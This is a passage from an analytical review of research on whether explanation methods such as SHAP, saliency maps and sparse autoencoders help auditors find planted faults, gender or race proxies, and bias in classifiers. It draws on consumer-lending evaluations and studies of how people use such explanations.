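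The explanations had some effect on people who had received no warning. Those shown saliency maps or concept scores gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, one point lower than the clean one, while people without explanations gave both models a 4. Calling these two methods "ineffective" may therefore be slightly too harsh. But 3 is still the middle of the scale, and a company whose reviewers gave that rating might well release the model.

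### A trained classifier in place of the auditor

The poor results could mean that the explanations lack the necessary information, or that people cannot see it. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tried to separate these possibilities by replacing the human auditor with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean networks to recognize simple shapes. The classifier learned from explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then had to tell faulty from clean from explanations of the other 60, where guessing would be right half the time.

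On one set of images, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heatmaps from Integrated Gradients and 80% to 89% with influential training images. On a set of three-dimensional shapes, it used heatmaps to identify faulty networks at least 98% of the time, whether the signal was a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image. Concept-based explanations did worst overall, at 57% to 74%.

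The heatmaps of three-dimensional shapes revealed a faulty network even when the image lacked the signal and belonged to an unrelated class, though people looking at these maps would see nothing obviously wrong. This result is much more favorable than the earlier study's, and it suggests that the failure is at least partly due to the limits of human perception.

Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a toy example, heatmaps made of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known signals, and an ideal heatmap scored 1. Cardozo and colleagues' own classifier fell to 51% on the noise, about as good as guessing.

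However, their classifier learned from dozens of networks with the same fault it later had to detect, an advantage a real auditor would lack. Although nobody described the signal to the classifier, it had already seen examples. A regulator could copy this by training some models that rely on the college flag and some that do not, but a regulator who already suspected the flag could simply switch it and see whether the decision changed. It would be more useful to train the classifier on some kinds of fault and test it on a different kind.

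More recent work on text also finds that explanations help when the auditor knows which feature to check. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 variants of attribution methods on models that detect hate speech. The study measured the models' existing bias, rather than planting one, by replacing words for one race, gender or religion with words for another and recording how much the prediction changed. It then checked whether the attribution to those words was larger where the prediction changed more.

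The best methods generally gave high correlations. One of them was occlusion, which removes a word and measures the effect. Its success is not surprising, because it is close to the direct test. Other methods did well or badly depending on how the software combined many internal numbers into one score per word. The explanations were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models, which is closer to what a lender would want to do before releasing one. Wang and colleagues also supplied the list of sensitive words, which an auditor looking for an unknown proxy would not have.

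### Finding gender inside a classifier

Another approach is to examine a network's internal values instead of its inputs. A sparse autoencoder breaks these values down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally each feature corresponds to something a person can recognize, such as words associated with women.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of experiment on a classifier that used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to sort short biographies by occupation. They trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender and occupation matched perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

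The classifier had mostly learned gender. Its output matched a person's gender 87.4% of the time and their occupation only 61.9% of the time. The researchers found 67 internal features that accounted for its decisions and read the passages that activated each one most strongly. They judged that 55 of the features had nothing to do with occupation and switched them off.

| Classifier | Matches occupation | Matches gender | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
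|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This result is impressive because nothing in the training data indicated that gender was the wrong thing to learn. Similarly, the training data for a classifier built to imitate Rule P could not show whether the flag or the campus account was the forbidden input. In the gender experiment, the people reading the features had to make that judgment, but they had created the problem themselves and knew that gender was involved. Marks and colleagues say the method works without knowing the unwanted signal in advance, but a proper test of that claim would need readers who did not know the signal.

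Other groups have repeated the experiment with different tools. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used autoencoders specialized for the subject and raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 76.0% to 88.5% without retraining the classifier. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) matched or slightly improved on the original accuracy with fewer features and much less computing time. Its classifiers' outputs agreed with gender close to 50% of the time. These repetitions make the original finding more credible, but they use the same biographies and known confound.

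Researchers also turned the experiment into an automatic benchmark. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human reader with a rule that removes the features most associated with the unwanted signal, and Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, included the result in a widely used set of tests. The score is the share of lost accuracy that the removal recovers:

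score = (accuracy after removal − biased accuracy) / (unbiased accuracy − biased accuracy)

For the classifier above, removing the 55 features by hand recovers (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

The automatic score has proved unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested it on an artificial model with 16,384 known features, which made it possible to build a perfect autoencoder for comparison. At the standard setting, the perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. When the rule removed 50 or more features, better autoencoders tended to score worse. On a real language model, an autoencoder's score sometimes fell with more training.

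Chanin advises against using the score, but *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (November 2026) still reports it. The audit means that a good automatic score is weak evidence that an autoencoder would isolate gender in a new model, but it does not undermine the results of people who read the features themselves. Chanin also cites several studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods trained on labeled examples. An auditor who has data on applicants' sex could use those methods instead.

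### Tests on tabular data

Few recent benchmarks seem to test models built to rely on a known feature in tabular data, and even fewer seem to use credit data with a protected attribute or its proxy as that feature. Katakam (2026), a researcher at the consumer finance company Credit Karma, notes in *AGOP-IxG* that tests with known answers are "less common for tabular data" than for images.

Katakam generated records with 20 inputs, of which only five or six determined the outcome, and measured how much of each explanation went to the irrelevant ones:

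| How the inputs determine the outcome | SHAP | LIME | Katakam's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 16% | 17% | 7% |
| Curves and a few products | 41% | 62% | 24% |
| Mostly products of two inputs | 50% | 63% | 40% |

These figures may overstate the errors of SHAP and LIME. Katakam judged the explanations against the formula that generated the data, not against the trained networks. On the two harder tasks, the networks fit every training label, including the random errors, but got only about 85% of new cases right. Networks that memorize random errors may well use the irrelevant inputs, and an explanation that gives those inputs some credit would then be accurate. Zhang and colleagues warned about this problem. Changing the irrelevant inputs and checking the effect on the output would have shown whether the networks used them.

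Katakam also tested the methods on the Adult data and a credit-card default dataset of 30,000 customers. This test removed the inputs that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured the loss in accuracy. The losses were nearly the same for all the methods. Neither dataset had a planted feature, so the test cannot show whether any of the methods would have found a prohibited feature.

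*Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection* (2025) comes closer to the audit question. It takes artificial models with known biases, one against women and another against Black women, and tests whether a method based on structured arguments can detect them. On the first model, 96% to 100% of the cases the method flagged were biased, and it flagged 87% to 90% of all biased cases. An existing method did equally well but took longer. These results are good for a known protected attribute, but they do not cover a proxy that nobody has thought of.

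### From images to loans

The image experiments may understate how well explanations can reveal simple proxies in lending. A bright patch on an X-ray needs interpretation, but a credit model's inputs have names, so an auditor who sees −0.67 next to "college flag" knows what to investigate. The flag can also appear in explanations for people who do not have it, as it does under Rule P. Independent Shapley values should also avoid the false alarms that saliency maps gave for tags, provided that the software calculates them accurately, though conditional Shapley values could produce them.

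Blur probably has a closer counterpart in lending than the tag does. If a model adds up, with equal weights, the 100 weak inputs that together identify an applicant's sex 84% of the time, each gets about 1% of the attribution on average. No single input would stand out, just as nothing in the saliency maps pointed to the blur. An auditor would have to think to test the inputs as a group.

Real proxies are also likely to be weaker than planted ones. The signals that Adebayo and colleagues planted changed more than 85% of the predictions they could change, and they did not coincide with any medical finding. In a credit model, a prohibited input might change decisions only for borderline applicants and overlap with income or past repayments, which the lender is allowed to use. Detection rates for strong planted signals therefore probably overstate how often an auditor would detect weaker proxies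 with the same tools. An experimenter could test this by planting the flag at several strengths, including some below the 0.1 cut-off, and adding a permitted input that almost always agrees with it.

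## Explanations and fairness checks on real lending data

Real credit models have no deliberately planted faults, so analysts have no known answer to check an explanation against. Instead, they compare attributions across groups, compare attributions with approval rates and repayment, and test whether changing the features identified in an explanation changes the score.

Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020), in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, offer a simple version of the first check. They trained a model to imitate COMPAS, the reoffending score, with race as an input. Race's Shapley value had an average size of 0.05, compared with 0.01 for a randomly shuffled copy of race. The shuffled value gives a rough idea of how large an attribution can get by chance. But they also wrongly treat a negligible attribution to the protected attribute as equivalent to demographic parity. Under Rule P,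 the independent Shapley value for sex is zero, yet approval rates for men and women differ by 26.6 percentage points.

### Eleven tools and four credit models

Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, report the only public, independent evaluation of explanation tools in consumer lending that they knew of. They carried it out at Stanford with FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that tests financial technology. They trained four models on credit bureau records to predict whether credit card applicants from 2011 and 2012 would default. A logistic regression and a small neural network used a few dozen inputs each, while a large neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, used 652. None of the models received income, location or an existing credit score.

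Seven technology companies took part with their own tools, and the researchers added open-source ones. In one task, the tools had to name the four features that best explained each of 3,000 refusals. The researchers then looked for another applicant with nearly the same values for those four features and checked whether the model refused that person too. Under Rule P, an explanation that cites the flag would pass this check, because the rule refuses everyone who has it. An explanation that cites a refused woman's sufficient income would fail, because the rule approves 79% of people with sufficient income.

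The tools that did well on this task used SHAP and picked the features that pushed the score furthest toward default. Tools that ranked features by the absolute size of their SHAP values, or used LIME, worked adequately on the simple models but poorly on the complex ones. Ranking by absolute size can list a feature that counted in the applicant's favor as a reason for refusal, as it would with income (+0.12) in the example.

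A second task is closer to a discrimination audit. The researchers used each tool to identify the ten features that contributed most to the difference in scores between minority (Black or Hispanic) applicants and White applicants, with race estimated from names and addresses. They then reweighted the data so that an identified feature had the same distribution in both groups, and measured how much the adverse impact ratio rose. They compared this with the rise from equalizing a randomly chosen feature.

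| How the tool chose features | Tools | Beat a random feature | Average rise in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, combined with group membership | 6 | 98% | 0.17 |
| Other measures of importance, combined with group membership | 2 | 88% | 0.17 |
| No measure of importance to the model | 3 | 19% | 0.06 |

One of the three tools in the bottom row searched only for inputs that predict race, so it measured proxy capacity. The group's poor result is some evidence from real data that proxy capacity is a bad indicator of what a model uses.

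A weakness of reweighting is that it also changes everything correlated with the named feature. Suppose a tool attributed the gap under Rule P to the campus account, which the rule ignores. Everyone with the flag has an account and nobody else does, so equalizing accounts would also equalize flags. The gap would disappear, and the tool would pass despite naming the wrong input.

The researchers therefore ran a second test that changed the ten named features directly and left the others alone. For XGBoost, this reduced the gap in average scores from 0.57 standard deviations to 0.51, a small effect for ten features, while changing ten random features left it at 0.57. Measured by approvals instead of average scores, only 4% of the lists for XGBoost led to any improvement, and the average adverse impact ratio fell from 0.63 to 0.51. In a complex model, the same change can raise one applicant's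 score and lower another's, so it's hard to say in advance which direction is favorable.

### How far the tools agreed

For each pair of tools, Blattner and Spiess counted how many of the ten named features appeared on both lists:

| Tools compared | Simple models | Complex models |
|---|---|---|
| The three that did best on the tests | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| All six that used SHAP | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| The three with no measure of importance | 0.7 | 0.9 |

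Two random lists would share about two features for the simple models and almost none for the complex ones. The best tools therefore agreed far more than they would by chance, but two SHAP-based tools explaining the same complex model typically shared only two features.

The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to inputs that record nearly the same thing, such as payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Grouping the inputs into 14 types of information raised the agreement among SHAP-based tools on complex models from 2.1 to 3.6. Grouping them by loan product raised it to 7.2, but with only four categories, the lists were almost certain to overlap.

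For a lender writing a refusal letter, it may not matter which of several late-payment features a tool lists. It matters more to an auditor looking for one prohibited feature, because one tool could list that feature while another lists a permitted one instead.

The companies' counterfactual explanations, which proposed changes that would get each refused applicant approved within a year, varied even more. For a typical pair of companies, the two proposals had no feature in common for 62% to 88% of applicants, depending on the model. A proposal that leaves out a forbidden feature is therefore very weak evidence that the model does not use that feature.

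Another reason for caution is that the credit bureau required the researchers to hide the descriptions of some features, so the companies could not always judge whether a named feature was a plausible stand-in for race. Also, because the right answer was unknown, the tests could show only that the features a tool picked did better than random or closely correlated ones, not that they were the most important.

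### Finding the cause of a gap and reducing it

Lenders have traditionally reduced disparities by finding and then dropping or adjusting the features that contribute most to them. In the evaluation, dropping the features that the tools identified usually made the complex models less accurate without making them much fairer. Automated methods did better. Some train the model to predict default and reduce the gap between groups at the same time, and others search through many versions of a model. They typically raised the adverse impact ratio by about 0.10 and reduced the AUC by about 0.025.

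The likely reason is redundant encoding. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (Atif and Giudici, 2026) cites similar evidence from Hurlin and colleagues, who found that removing a variable from a credit-scoring model and refitting the model does not necessarily restore fairness.

Explanations can still help find prohibited features. Lenders who find that their model relies on one should remove it, whether or not doing so shrinks the approval gap. Conversely, an automated search could narrow the gap under Rule P by approving some applicants with lower incomes while still refusing everyone with the flag.

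FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a summary of the project for policymakers, acknowledges that current techniques can assess individual inputs but "cannot directly identify" combinations that a complex model builds internally. This limit matters for detecting proxies. The summary suggests that better methods for reducing disparities may partly make up for it. That seems right if the goal is to narrow gaps between groups, but not if the auditor has to establish what the model uses.

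In April 2026 FinRegLab published a follow-up, *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting*. It grew out of discussions with banks in a working group convened under a program of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator. One practice it describes is checking how reliable an explanation technique is in the setting where the bank will use it. This fits the 2023 evaluation's finding that no tool did best at every task. The framework describes approaches that banks can take, and the government has not endorsed it.

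### Race in mortgage decisions

US lenders report details of mortgage applications, including the applicant's race, under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) trained several models on this data to predict refusals and used Shapley values to compare how much each model relied on race. According to Atif and Giudici's account of the study, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, was fairer than a logistic regression. Babaei and colleagues (2025) found that race could appear to matter little across all loans but still matter a great deal for large ones.

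Giudici and Neelakantan, in *Shapley values and fairness*, give figures for the same pattern, from 157,269 applications made in New York in 2017. They trained separate models on all loans, on loans below the median amount and on loans above it. The table shows race's share of the total attribution:

| Model | All loans | Small loans | Large loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 34% | 13% | 43% |
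| Random forest | 3% | 1% | 91% |

They call the random forest's result an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses when one combines them. Here is how that can happen with approvals:

| | Women approved | Men approved |
|---|---|---|
| Small loans | 320 of 400 (80%) | 200 of 250 (80%) |
| Large loans | 40 of 100 (40%) | 160 of 250 (64%) |
| All loans | 360 of 500 (72%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |

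Women are approved less often than men for large loans, but fewer of them apply for one, so the overall approval rates are equal. Comparing those rates would not reveal the problem, but Shapley values would partly reveal it. If a model used only sex and loan size and gave the approval chances in the table, the independent Shapley value for sex would be −0.09 for women seeking large loans and −0.03 for women seeking small ones. Its average absolute value would be 0.08 for large loans and 0.04 for all loans.

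The New York data does not seem to fit this explanation, because the racial difference in refusals remains when the loans are combined. The reported correlation between race and refusal implies that lenders refused Black applicants roughly 4 percentage points more often than White applicants overall.

A more likely explanation is that the table reports shares. Suppose that, for small loans, race moves the predicted chance of refusal by 0.2 percentage points on average and the other inputs move it by 19.8. For large loans, race moves it by 0.9 and the others by 0.1. Race's share is then 1% for small loans and 90% for large loans. With equal numbers of small and large loans, its overall share is 1.1 out of 21, or about 5%. The 90% share corresponds to an effect of less than one percentage point. We can't tell whether the real effect was this small, because the paper gives only shares and the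 three random forests are different models.

Giudici and Neelakantan also tested whether the importance rankings for small and large loans were correlated. They found no significant correlation for either the logistic regression (−0.08) or the random forest (0.02). They interpret this as a significant difference between the rankings for the logistic regression but not for the random forest, although both correlations are close to zero. With only six features, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test provides little evidence about whether the rankings differ.

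Even a large and stable attribution to race would not prove that the lenders discriminated. The models had at most seven inputs, including income, loan amount and loan purpose, but nothing about credit history. If lenders refused applicants with poor credit histories, and such histories were more common among Black applicants, the models could use race as a proxy for credit history. The same thing happens when a surrogate for Rule N includes sex but not income. The results do show that a model trained on these decisions may use race if it is available, and that auditors should look at large loans separately.

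### Marital status, age and credit limit in Taiwan

The Taiwanese data seems to show outcome checks failing and explanations succeeding. Navya and colleagues, who predicted gender from this data with an AUC of 0.65, also trained twelve models to predict default. All twelve passed three fairness checks by gender, with adverse impact ratios close to 1 and differences in approval and error rates close to zero.

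They then computed SHAP values. Marital status, age and education each got more attribution than any financial input in the models that had access to personal details, with marital status reaching a share of nearly 20%. In the models with only financial inputs, the most recent repayment status had the largest share, at 13% to 29%. The researchers call the credit limit a dominant factor, but its share in these models was only 2% to 11%.

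They conclude that marital status, age and credit limit are proxies for gender, and that the models use them to discriminate while appearing fair. The attributions don't establish this, because a high attribution for marital status shows only that a model uses it. The model might use it because married and single people of the same gender repay differently, rather than because it reveals gender.

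The researchers also compared the attributions for women and men using a t-statistic, which measures the difference between two averages relative to the variation expected by chance. The t-statistic was 2.4 for education, −2.1 for marital status and −7.0 for age. They take this to mean that the models assess men and women differently.

But average attributions can differ because the groups differ in the feature itself, even if the model treats identical files the same way. Under Rule N, income is the only input, and its average attribution is −0.135 for women and +0.135 for men. The t-statistic for that difference is about 9, larger than any in the Taiwan study, even though the rule applies the same test to everyone. Large samples can also produce large t-statistics from small differences. If the figures cover all 30,000 customers, with roughly equal numbers of women and men, a t-statistic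 of 7 corresponds to a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

The models could still be using gender proxies. If one proxy lowered women's scores and another raised them, the two could offset each other, and the fairness checks would show no gap. The data includes gender, so the researchers could test this by comparing repayment by marital status within each gender.

The attributions showed that the models relied heavily on marital status and age, which US credit law protects independently of gender. The fairness checks could not reveal this because they compared approvals only by gender.

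### Predicting a person's group from the explanations

An auditor can test whether all the attributions together predict group membership, instead of comparing them one feature at a time. Mougan and colleagues developed such a test, and *Fairness Audits*, the documentation for the open-source tool nobias, describes the procedure. The software computes Shapley values for each person and trains a second classifier to predict the protected attribute from those values. An AUC well above 0.5 means the model's explanations differ between groups. If the second classifier is a logistic regression, its weights suggest which features are responsible.

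This test can detect any group difference in scores that a test of the scores can detect, because a person's Shapley values add up to their score minus the average score, so anyone with the explanation can recover the score. The explanation can't always be recovered from the score, because different explanations can add up to the same score. Under Rule P, the decisions predict sex with an AUC of 0.63 and the explanations with an AUC of 0.69, because the explanations also show which refused applicants have the flag. Under Rule N, both give 0.635, because the decisions depend only on income.

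The advantage is greater when two proxies offset each other. Suppose Rule P also refuses graduates of a few mostly male colleges. These graduates are 200 men and 10 women, none of whom have the first flag. The rule now approves 40.6% of each sex, so it satisfies demographic parity exactly and its decisions carry no information about an applicant's sex. But the attributions show which flag each person has, and one can use them to guess sex correctly 69% of the time. The documentation describes the method as a way to find out whether a model violates demographic parity, but in this case it would wrongly indicate a violation.

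The test also improves on predicting the group from the inputs, because an input that the model ignores gets an independent Shapley value of zero for everyone and so cannot help the second classifier. For example, if a lender records the flag but decides on income alone, predicting sex from the inputs would raise an alarm about the flag, but predicting it from the explanations would not.

However, the AUC does not measure how much the group-related inputs affect decisions. In a model that adds up weighted inputs, a smaller weight only shrinks the attributions, and a classifier can learn just as much from numbers a thousand times smaller. If a credit model gave tiny weights to the 400 weak inputs that together identify sex 98% of the time, the second classifier could predict sex from their attributions just as accurately, even though those inputs almost never changed a decision. An auditor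 who gets a high AUC should therefore neutralize the suspect inputs and count how many decisions change. The AUC also can't distinguish a forbidden flag from a permitted income requirement, since both can make explanations differ by sex.

### Wrong predictions and hidden differences between models

Repayment records can reveal problems that no attribution shows. In the evaluation by Blattner and Spiess, XGBoost would have refused many applicants who did not go on to default, and its refusal rate for these applicants was 16 percentage points higher among minority applicants than among White applicants. Every model also ranked minority applicants less accurately by risk, with an AUC 0.05 or 0.06 lower. Attributions describe how a model arrives at a score and are calculated without repayment data, so an explanation could be perfectly faithful to a model that is wrong about one group much more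 often than another.

Atif and Giudici combine the two kinds of check. They trained four models on mortgage data without race as an input and compared the sizes of the prediction errors for different racial groups. To test whether the differences could be due to chance, they shuffled the group labels many times and recomputed them. The differences were significant for all four models. They then removed features one at a time to see how the disparity changed, and concluded that no single feature or type of model was responsible. An auditor looking for one forbidden input might therefore have missed the disparity.

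However, models with similar outcomes can work quite differently. The large neural network and XGBoost produced nearly the same racial gap in average scores, 0.55 and 0.57 standard deviations. Yet the lists of ten features that the same tool produced for each model had only 3.6 features in common on average. Some of that difference may be noise in the explanations, since closely related inputs can easily replace one another in the lists. But if only one of the two models used a forbidden input, an auditor could not tell which one from the gap in average scores, but could at least use the lists to decide which inputs to change first.

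## Studies of people looking for bias with explanations

A list of influential inputs helps an audit only if the person reading it draws the right conclusion. Suppose a loan officer sees explanations of Rule P's refusals, with −0.67 next to the college flag. The officer might notice that something is unfair. To judge the model correctly, the officer would also have to clear Rule N, whose approval rates are nearly the same. Deciding more fairly would mean approving the 147 applicants whom Rule P refuses only because of the flag. People can do one of these without the others. For example, an officer might notice the flag and still refuse the applicants, because the explanation seems to show that graduates of those colleges are bad risks.

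### A lending experiment with women's colleges

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment very close to the running example. The researchers took about 14,000 real loans from the lending website Prosper and assigned each borrower an invented gender, so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time. They also assigned each borrower a college, which was a proxy for gender because some were women's colleges. One logistic regression had gender as an input, and another had college instead.

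The researchers recruited 369 people online and kept the 350 who passed their attention checks. Each participant judged ten applicants, received some information about the model, and then judged ten more. For each applicant, participants saw six facts, including either gender or college, and the model's prediction of whether the person would repay on time or late. In each set of ten, the model predicted on-time repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men, a ratio of 0.67 between the women's rate and the men's. Some participants also saw an explanation, which was a bar chart of how far each fact pushed the prediction toward "on time" or "late".

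Between the two sets, everyone received a bias disclosure, which gave the model's approval ratio and pointed out that it was below 80%. Some of those with the college model also received a correlation disclosure, which showed how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The others learned only that models can discriminate through proxies, with zip code and race as the example. That made six groups:

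| Biased input | Disclosure | People with explanations | People without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Bias | 68 | 51 |
| College | Bias | 69 | 45 |
| College | Bias and correlation | 69 | 48 |

After each set, participants rated how much they agreed that the system was fair across genders, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers also calculated the adverse impact ratio of each participant's own decisions (the "approval ratio" below). The table shows the effect of each change on the two measures. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

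| Change | Gender model: fairness rating | Gender model: approval ratio | College model: fairness rating | College model: approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations | −0.89* | −0.13* | +0.11 | −0.10* |
| Disclosing bias, no explanations | −0.29 | +0.09 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Disclosing bias and correlation, no explanations | – | – | −0.42* | +0.06 |
| Disclosing bias, with explanations | −0.01 | +0.09 | −0.43* | +0.10* |
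| Disclosing bias and correlation, with explanations | – | – | −0.66* | +0.16* |
| Explanations and bias disclosure, compared with neither | −1.01* | +0.01 | −0.27* | −0.03 |
| Explanations and both disclosures, compared with none | – | – | −0.46* | +0.03 |

Participants noticed the bias when the chart included gender. They rated the model almost a point less fair than people without charts did, and the share who cited unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with it rose by 33 percentage points. Neither measure changed significantly when the chart included the college.

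But the charts made decisions less equal with both models. Approvals of women fell by 13 percentage points with the gender model and 7 with the college model, while approvals of men hardly changed. Written comments suggest this happened because people without charts relied on their own impressions of a college, while some who saw charts followed the model's rating and wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college." Even after the disclosure, one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to."

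The disclosures helped most when people also had charts. Participants with charts who learned about both the bias and the colleges rated the college model 0.66 points less fair than before, and their approval rate for women rose by 10 percentage points. Without charts, the same information lowered the fairness ratings but did not significantly change the decisions. Some participants had trouble remembering which colleges were for women, which may have limited the effect.

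However, the improvement is only relative to people who had explanations without disclosures. Explanations lowered the approval ratio, and adding disclosures roughly restored it. People who had both explanations and disclosures were better at recognizing the bias than people who had neither, but their decisions were no fairer.

The drop in the approval ratio is harder to interpret because the invented genders really did predict repayment and participants had to predict repayment, with no mention of fairness until after the first ten applicants. Someone who predicted every outcome correctly would on average approve women at 0.67 times the rate for men (40/60), the same ratio as the model's. The charts also raised participants' accuracy, by about 4 percentage points for the gender model and 2 for the college model. Participants may therefore have learned a real pattern that a lender cannot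 lawfully use, rather than been misled about who would repay.

The researchers also counted a "neutral" answer as agreement with the model. Some participants who recognized the bias against women's colleges answered "neutral", so the approval ratios may understate how much these participants doubted the predictions.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether people can judge a model correctly, because both models were biased. A participant who called every model unfair would have been right every time.

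### Telling a biased model from a cleaner one

The dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues included clean models, and so did an earlier study of criminal risk scores. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, trained one model to predict reoffending from the COMPAS data, with race as an input, and another on a version of the data that they had altered to reduce racial bias. The alteration shrank the weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036. They asked 160 US crowdworkers to rate the fairness of six predictions each, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each person saw explanations in one of four styles:

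- the weight the model gives to each feature
- for each feature, the share of similar people in the training data who had the predicted outcome
- any change to a single feature that would have reversed the prediction, which is a counterfactual explanation
- the outcomes of people with an identical or very similar record

On average, the participants correctly rated the biased model less fair than the cleaner one, and they gave lower fairness ratings to cases in which changing the defendant's race would have reversed the prediction. The two explanation styles that concern an individual case made the difference between cases clearer than the two that describe the model or its data as a whole.

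Counterfactual explanations seemed to work best, but only for people who already objected to the use of race. About a third of the participants considered its use fair or were neutral. Being told that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction did not lower these participants' fairness ratings, and they rated the biased model no less fair than the cleaner one. This result is tentative because the advantage of counterfactual explanations became statistically significant only after the researchers added participants' opinions about the use of race to the analysis, and each combination of model and explanation style had only about 20 people. Personal opinions should also matter less in a professional audit, where law or company policy determines which features are prohibited.

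The style of explanation also affected fairness ratings for reasons unrelated to race. People tended to give the lowest ratings when they saw the outcomes of similar defendants, even though the models were the same. One participant objected that the software had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom barely half had reoffended. In 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of the identical people had the outcome that the model predicted, so the explanation contradicted the prediction. People can therefore give a model a low fairness rating because they object to the explanation.

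Dodge and colleagues also made the problem easier to find than it would be in practice. Changing race reversed only 23 of about 1,000 predictions, but these made up a third of the cases each participant saw. Six cases drawn at random would include at least one of them about 13% of the time. All 23 were very close to the model's threshold, so an auditor who reads individual explanations should choose borderline cases. The study did not measure decisions made with the model's help, because participants made their own predictions before they saw the model's.

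An explanation can also mislead careful readers by leaving out a prohibited feature. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) reports a small study in which most law students trusted a model that used race and gender after seeing a summary that mentioned neither.

### Overriding a model for the wrong reasons

People who think a model is unfair may start to overrule it, but whether this helps depends on which predictions they overrule. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 lay people to decide whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher, and paid a bonus for correct answers. Everyone saw the same recommendations from an AI model. One group saw no explanations, another saw explanations from a model that used job-related words such as "faculty" and "kindergarten",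 and the third saw explanations from a model that used gender-related words such as pronouns, "husband" and "wife".

The researchers picked 14 biographies on which the two models agreed. Both models were right about eight, and all six mistakes matched gender stereotypes, with three female professors labeled as teachers and three male teachers labeled as professors.

Participants noticed the gendered words and gave that model an average fairness score of 2.54 out of 5, compared with 3.53 for the other. The lower score was correct as a judgment about what the models used but wrong as a judgment about outcomes, because the two models made exactly the same mistakes about the same people. A reader who judges the same way might approve of a credit model whose explanations mention only income and employment, even if it turns away as many reliable women as Rule P does.

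Participants who rated a model least fair overruled 52% of its recommendations, while those who rated it most fair overruled 31%. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas article about the study, Gallaga reports a difference of 4.5 percentage points in the overruling rate between the gendered and job-related explanations. People generally overruled more incorrect recommendations than correct ones, but explanations did not improve that ratio, and those who saw gendered words overruled more of both kinds. Accuracy was 59% without explanations, 58% with the gendered words and 57% with the job-related words, and these differences were not statistically significant. Accepting every recommendation would have given an accuracy of 57%.

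Highlighting gendered words made decisions more equal by one measure. Without explanations, participants mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers but only 22% of the men, a gap of 19 percentage points. The gap was about 10 points with gendered words highlighted, but it grew with job-related words highlighted. Schoeffer and colleagues stress that the gap narrowed because participants made fewer of these errors about women and more about men, not because they got better at detecting the model's mistakes. A regulator who looked only at the gap would overestimate how much the explanations helped.

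The model with gendered words also used less obvious ones, such as "dance" and "engineering". Participants rated the model as a whole, so their ratings don't show whether they would have objected to the subtle words alone. The results for the college model in the lending experiment suggest that many would not have.

### Whether the effect lasts

If explanations make people more accepting of a biased model, they might also absorb its bias and keep it after they stop using the model. Wang, Liang and Yin tested this in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* with an online bidding game. Participants acted as travel agents who bid for New York rental listings, each with a Black or a White host. They earned more if they bid low, but nothing if they bid less than the host would accept. For the first ten listings, most participants saw price predictions from either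 a strongly biased or a nearly unbiased model, with or without SHAP explanations. For the next ten, everyone bid without a model. The analysis covers 459 people.

While the model was available, explanations made bids less equal. In pairs of listings that were nearly identical except for the host's race, the median participant without explanations bid the same for both hosts, while the median participant with explanations bid less for the Black host, by 3.6% of the client's budget (roughly $7 to $9). Across all ten listings, explanations widened the median gap by only 1.2% of the budget. The choice of model had a much larger effect. The median gap was 8.2% with the strongly biased model and 0.4% with the other.

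The explanations of the strongly biased model plainly showed that it predicted a lower price when the host was Black. The researchers suggest that participants took this as a hidden pattern in the data rather than a warning. The experiment recorded participants' bids but not their opinions of the model, so it can't show whether they noticed the bias and went along with it or never thought of it as bias.

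The pattern was real, as in the lending experiment. Among comparable listings, Black hosts charged an average of $135 a night and White hosts $162. Participants earned more for guessing the host's price accurately, so they had a financial reason to follow the model.

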